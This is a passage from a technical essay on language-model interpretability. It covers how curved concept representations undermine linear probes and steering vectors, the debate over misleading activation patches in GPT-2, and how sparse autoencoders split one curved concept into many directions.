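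In *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies*, Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues (2021) surveyed non-binary people about the harms, including misgendering and erasure, that result when English-language software treats gender as binary. They argue that representations such as GloVe and BERT capture and perpetuate these harms. A program that reads gender from one direction with a threshold at zero must assign everyone to one of two groups, so it will misgender some people even if it measures the projection perfectly.

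You can detect this error by collecting examples of the states that the projection merges, such as mixed and neutral reviews, and training a classifier to separate them using the whole activation vector. If the classifier succeeds on new examples, the projection is discarding information present in the activations. Training the classifier takes very little compute, but finding the examples is harder because the standard datasets usually have only two labels.

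Curved representations cause a different reading error, in which a direction works over only part of a concept's range. *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one roughly matched the distribution. As the mean was varied from 300 to 700, with the standard deviation kept at 100, the activations moved along a smooth curve.

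Nine probes, one for each mean tested, together identified the right mean 87 percent of the time in the first layer and 99 percent in the last. But a probe trained only to separate a mean of 300 from a mean of 350 got steadily worse at separating neighbouring means further along the curve.

If a concept's values lie along a quarter circle, a single direction can track them well in one part of the range and poorly in another. On a circle of radius 1, the curve runs almost straight up near 0 degrees, so the vertical coordinate rises by 0.17 between 0 and 10 degrees. Near 90 degrees the curve runs almost sideways, and the same coordinate rises by only 0.015 between 80 and 90 degrees. Training a probe on one part of the range and testing it on another is therefore a simple check for curvature, if you have labelled examples from the whole range.

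A single axis can still be good enough for measuring a concept with a richer structure. Kozlowski and Boutyline compared projections of 360 words onto their 32 axes with ratings from a survey of 1,750 Americans. Although the axes overlap heavily, the correlations ranged from just over 0.3 to more than 0.8. Projections onto the axes with the highest correlations are useful estimates of how people would rate a word, but those with the lowest explain only about a tenth of the variation in the ratings.

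### Steering off the curve

On the weekday circle, Monday is at (1, 0) and Thursday is at (−0.90, 0.43). The midpoint of the straight line between them is (0.05, 0.22), which is 0.22 from the centre and between 0.8 and 1.2 from each of the seven days, so it isn't close to any of them. The shorter route around the circle passes through Tuesday and Wednesday.

A steering vector also points in the same direction wherever you apply it, but moving around a circle means constantly changing direction. Suppose someone uses the vector from Monday to Thursday, (−1.90, 0.43), to move any day forward by three. It works exactly for Monday. But it moves Friday from (−0.90, −0.43) to (−2.80, 0), whose angle is halfway between Thursday and Friday. Friday has moved back half a day instead of forward to Monday.

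Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared straight and curved routes between activations in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" and averaged the activations for each correct answer. The straight route ran from one average to another, while the curved route followed a smooth curve fitted through all the averages. They replaced the model's activation with each of 50 points along a route and recorded the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers.

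Probability moved smoothly from one day to the next along the curve, but along the straight line it jumped between days that aren't neighbours. Near the middle of the line, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day.

To measure how unnatural the outputs were, the researchers fitted a second curve to the model's ordinary output probabilities. The distance between two sets of probabilities p and q was

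−log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

which is 0 when they are identical. The table gives the total distance from the curve of ordinary outputs over a whole route. The tasks have different numbers of possible answers, so only the comparison within each row is meaningful.

| Task | Straight route | Curved route |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

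The straight route strayed about 2.8 times as far as the curved one on average. This is partly expected, because the curved route passes through the average activations of ordinary inputs. That explains a second test less well. Wurgaft and colleagues started from the outputs and had an optimiser search for activations that would move the answers smoothly from one day to the next. The search didn't use the fitted activation curve, but its results lay much closer to that curve than a straight line did (R² of 0.77 versus 0.42 for weekdays, and 0.78 versus 0.23 for letters). The match was looser for ages (0.47 versus 0.24).

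Both routes have the same endpoints, so the straight push isn't always a mistake. One vector is enough if you only want to turn Monday into Thursday and you know you're starting from Monday. It fails when you want an intermediate value or start from a different day.

Leaving the curve can also change something you meant to keep fixed. Sarfati and colleagues wanted to move the mean of a predicted distribution from 300 to 500 while keeping its standard deviation at 100. They took the vector from the average activation for a mean of 300 to the average for 700, and added half of it to activations for 300. The mean moved as intended, but the distribution became much wider. When they followed the curve instead, the standard deviation stayed close to 100.

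Some widening would make sense if the halfway point acted like an even mixture of the two predictions. Mixing the distributions centred on 300 and 700 gives a mean of 500 but a standard deviation of √(100² + 200²), or about 224. The model's predictions also widened without intervention when the numbers in the prompt switched abruptly from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700. The predicted mean adjusted quickly, but the spread grew and then took about 300 tokens to return to normal. Pushing along a straight line may therefore produce something like real uncertainty, but that is still the wrong result for someone who wanted to change only the mean.

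When Sarfati and colleagues steered with the difference between their probe vectors for 700 and 300, the distribution widened too. Blending the nine probes smoothly, so that the steering direction changed along the way, kept the spread steady, but only for means between about 300 and 500. All of these results come from lists of numbers, where the researchers knew the right mean and spread in advance. The right intermediate points for a concept such as politeness are much harder to specify.

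The problem also occurs outside language models. Wurgaft and colleagues trained a small network to predict video frames of a car in a valley, then steered its representation of the car's position. When they steered along a straight path, the car became blurred or ambiguous and then jumped to its destination, whereas along a curved path it drove smoothly up the hill.

Curvature is only one reason steering fails. Wurgaft and colleagues cite studies in which adding a vector made text less fluent or less varied, or changed unrelated behaviour, and they suspect that assuming flat space caused these problems. Overlap between concepts would explain some of the unrelated changes even without curvature, as in the earlier example where steering for gender also made French words more likely. Kozlowski and Boutyline found that such side effects grew with the cosine between the two concepts' axes. Both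 the side effects and the intended effects were smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model than in the 3-billion one, so the larger model seems harder to steer in general.

A researcher can check for a curve by varying the strength of the push in small steps and looking at the outputs at each step. With the 50 steps and 16 prompts that Wurgaft and colleagues used, this takes 800 runs of the model for each pair of days. Fitting the curve takes more human effort, because someone has to know the concept's values, their order, and how to write prompts for each one.

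### A patch that works for the wrong reason

Researchers swap the component along a direction to test whether a model uses that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a swap can change the output as intended through a pathway that is inactive in ordinary runs.

Their simplest example is a network with one input x, three hidden units and one output. The hidden units take the values (x, 0, x), and their output weights are 0, 2 and 1, so the output always equals x. Only the third unit passes the input to the output. The first varies with the input but has an output weight of 0, and the second could affect the output but is always 0.

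We can now patch along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), which mixes the two units that don't affect the output in normal use. If the original input is 1 and the other input is 5, the hidden vectors are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), and their projections onto the direction are 0.71 and 3.54. Replacing the first projection with the second adds 2.83 × (0.71, 0.71, 0), or (2, 2, 0), to the original vector, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is now 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. This happens because the first unit's value differs between the two inputs, and the patch uses that difference to change the second unit, which changes the output.

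Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence about Mary and John going to the store that ends "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model should predict "Mary". Earlier research had shown that it does this partly by tracking whether the repeated name came first or second. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), the same method that found the most effective sentiment direction, to look for that information in the residual stream and in the hidden units of one feed-forward layer, which earlier work had found to contribute little to this task.

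Each patch's score is the percentage by which it reduced the model's preference for the right name. At 100 percent the preference is gone, and above 100 percent the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What the researchers patched | Feed-forward layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
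| The whole activation vector | −8% | 123.6% |

The feed-forward layer has 3,072 hidden units but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity can't affect anything later by themselves. Most of the patch's effect depended on those dimensions. Replacing the whole layer's activity, which should include any real signal, slightly strengthened the right answer. The direction in the residual stream passed both tests, so a single direction seems to be a good description of this piece of information, provided the researcher looks for it there and not in the feed-forward layer.

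Other results suggest that misleading directions are easy to find. When the researchers replaced the feed-forward layer's weights with random ones, they found a direction with an even stronger effect. The problem also remained when they patched 100 dimensions at once instead of one.

### The reply, and what has happened since

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They had developed DAS, so the criticism was partly of their own method.

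They argue that the test also rejects good directions. In the three-unit network, the direction (0, 0, 1) should pass, because the third unit carries the signal. But it has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), which doesn't affect the output because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. Patching with the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), changes the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so 80 percent of the effect disappears.

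The calculation is correct, but it depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length of about 0.45. If you scale it to length 1, as the definition of a direction requires, the patch changes the output all the way to 5. Both the good direction and the misleading one then pass the test, because both remainders point along (0, 2, 1), the network's output weights. The test can't distinguish them in a network with a single output. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in this example, since rotating the hidden layer gives the misleading direction the role of the good one. The measurements in GPT-2 are therefore more important than the toy network.

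Wu and colleagues also object to those measurements. The feed-forward patch made the model choose the wrong name only 4.2 percent of the time, which they count as finding nothing. They point out that a preference can fall by half without changing the model's behaviour. If the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the model still chooses it. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a task, so one that accounts for nearly half of the preference is significant even if it can't change the answer alone.

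A second experiment by Makelov and colleagues seems weaker. They trained each direction on a single pair of facts, to make a larger GPT-2 model give one landmark's location for another, such as saying that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Wu and colleagues reply that almost any method could learn to return one answer it has already seen, and that such a direction probably wouldn't work for other landmarks.

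The two groups agree on most of the facts. Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment and got almost the same results, with the patch succeeding 70 percent of the time in the residual stream and 4 percent in the feed-forward layer. They also expect directions with a disconnected part to be common. The groups disagree about what such a direction means. Wu and colleagues consider it a discovery about the network's structure, because real activity varies along disconnected directions too. That is fair if the claim is only that a patch along the direction can control the output, but the patch alone isn't enough evidence that the model normally uses the direction.

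A patch can also be harmless in one context and change the output in another. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a small network in which the same patch has no effect unless one number in the context is above 0.75. The paper recommends testing a patch in several contexts and reporting how far it moves the activations from their natural values.

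The dispute was hard to settle because nobody knew which successful patches in a real model worked for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (2026) addressed this in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by adding hidden pathways to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. Liu and Chen could then switch the pathways off to see which patches had depended on them.

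One task was to choose between "he" and "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that". When Liu and Chen trained a DAS direction on a model with one of the three more detectable kinds of hidden pathway planted in it, 81 to 100 percent of the direction's successes came mainly through that pathway, evidently because it was easier to use than the model's own. On a task about singular and plural verbs, the share varied from less than 1 percent in GPT-2 to 76 percent in Qwen2.5-7B. These figures don't show how common such pathways are naturally, since Liu and Chen designed theirs to have a strong effect.

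In the pronoun task, misleading patches could not be identified by checking whether they pushed the activation unusually far from its natural values, as a straight push across the weekday circle does. Patches that worked through a hidden pathway ended up closer to natural activations than genuine ones did. Liu and Chen suggest that the planted pathways let a small change alter the decision, while genuine patches often need a larger change to succeed.

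Their alternative is to look at what happens after the patch. They recorded the range of each later neuron in ordinary runs that gave the same answer, forced the neurons back into that range during the patched run, and measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. Given a random pair of one misleading and one genuine success, guessing would rank the misleading one higher 50 percent of the time. This score did so 82 to 100 percent of the time when the pathway drove individual neurons outside their usual range. In the three larger models, it did so only 39 to 70 percent of the time when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

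In models without planted pathways, standard patches almost never failed the check, with at most 0.8 percent of successes in any model and task relying on neurons outside their usual range. The exception was a search in Qwen2.5-7B that excluded the most obvious directions. About 30 percent of its successes in the verb task looked suspicious (49 out of 154, for example). These are only candidates, because later layers may react to the check itself.

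The current evidence supports Wu and colleagues on how often the detectable form of the problem occurs, at least on these simple tasks, and Makelov and colleagues on whether success alone can establish how a model works. We can conclude little from it about pathways that use normal values in unusual combinations, because when Liu and Chen planted such pathways, the same check detected at most 2.6 percent of the misleading successes.

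The safeguards that take the least computation are patching the whole component and removing the disconnected part of the direction, since each requires only one more set of runs. Removing the disconnected part is straightforward in a feed-forward layer, where the output weights determine what is disconnected. It is harder in the residual stream, because later components together read every direction there, so Makelov and colleagues had to know which attention heads mattered for the task. The check on later neurons needs many ordinary runs with the same answer, and Liu and Chen's version doesn't cover pathways through attention.

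You can also try to prevent the error during the search. In GPT-2, Liu and Chen penalised DAS for moving later activations away from their natural patterns. In the pronoun task, this cut the share of successes that came mainly through a detectable pathway from nearly 100 percent to under 5 percent, while the success rate fell only from 94–98 percent to 87–89 percent. When the search excluded the genuine direction, almost all the remaining successes were still misleading, even with the penalty.

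### One curve, many dictionary entries

Sparse autoencoders have a different problem with curved concepts, because they can describe one curve with many directions that look like separate concepts.

The penalty on total strength encourages this, as it did with the red circles. If an autoencoder has n directions evenly spaced around a circle, the points midway between two neighbours need the most total strength to rebuild. Each needs 1/cos(180°/n), compared with 1 if it had its own direction. The total is 1.41 for four directions, 1.08 for eight and 1.02 for sixteen.

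Each doubling of the number of directions helps, but less than the one before. This fits *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), which trained autoencoders on a circle and found that covering it with more directions, each active less often, could slightly reduce their loss. A larger autoencoder may therefore use some of its extra directions on circles it already covers. If so, the number of directions it learns is a poor estimate of the number of concepts in the model.

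Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways an autoencoder can represent a curve. It can use a few directions that span the space around the curve and are all active for every point. It can give each part of the curve its own direction. Or it can use many overlapping, partly redundant directions, an intermediate case they call dilution.

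Five types of autoencoder trained on activations from Llama 3.1 8B showed dilution, meaning that they needed many more directions to rebuild each curve than the handful of principal components that described it well. On the curve for years, some directions were active only for years ending in a particular digit, while others carried information about the decade.

Someone who looks at these directions one at a time could easily miss what connects them. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, the company's account of the same in-house research, gives temperature as an example. One direction was labeled "Cold weather and its effects", and another "Extreme heat and its effects on activities and environments". Both labels are reasonable, but neither shows that the two directions lie at opposite ends of one scale. Steering with only one of them can also push an activation off the curve,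 because the push is straight. Two training runs can also divide the same curve in different places, which may explain why autoencoders often learn different directions each time.

Grouping the directions can recover the curve. Engels and colleagues had found the weekday circle by grouping directions that point in similar ways. That works when neighbouring directions overlap, but a direction for years ending in 7 needn't resemble one for the 1980s. Bhalla and colleagues therefore looked at which directions are active on the same inputs. They recorded each direction i as sᵢ = 1 when active and −1 when inactive, and fitted the model

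p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

where the first sum runs over pairs of directions. Each hᵢ accounts for how often a direction is active overall. Jᵢⱼ is positive if two directions tend to be active together and negative if one tends to exclude the other, after allowing for all the rest. Strong values of either sign suggest that two directions belong to the same curve. "Cold" and "hot" may hardly ever be active together, for instance, precisely because they are alternatives on one scale.

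The researchers tested this on nine directions, three each for colours, weekdays and temperature. The values of J separated the three groups clearly, as did a simpler measure of how often directions are active together, but the similarity between directions did not. The test was small, and the researchers chose these directions because they already knew which curve each one belonged to. Applied to a whole autoencoder, the method also found groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and one that nobody was looking for, which tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is.

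Bhalla and colleagues still call this kind of recovery unreliable, because many directions respond to more than one thing and blur the groups. It is also a lot of work, because the autoencoder they used has 32,768 directions, eight for every dimension of the residual stream, which makes about 537 million possible pairs. If you already suspect a particular concept, a much easier check is to write prompts that cover its whole range and plot how active each direction is at each value. A row of overlapping humps indicates a curve.

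The separate directions are still useful for some purposes. The autoencoders that Bhalla and colleagues analysed reproduced more than 85 percent of the variance in the activations, so they keep most of the geometry, spread over many entries. If you only want to find texts about extreme heat, the direction with that label may be all you need.
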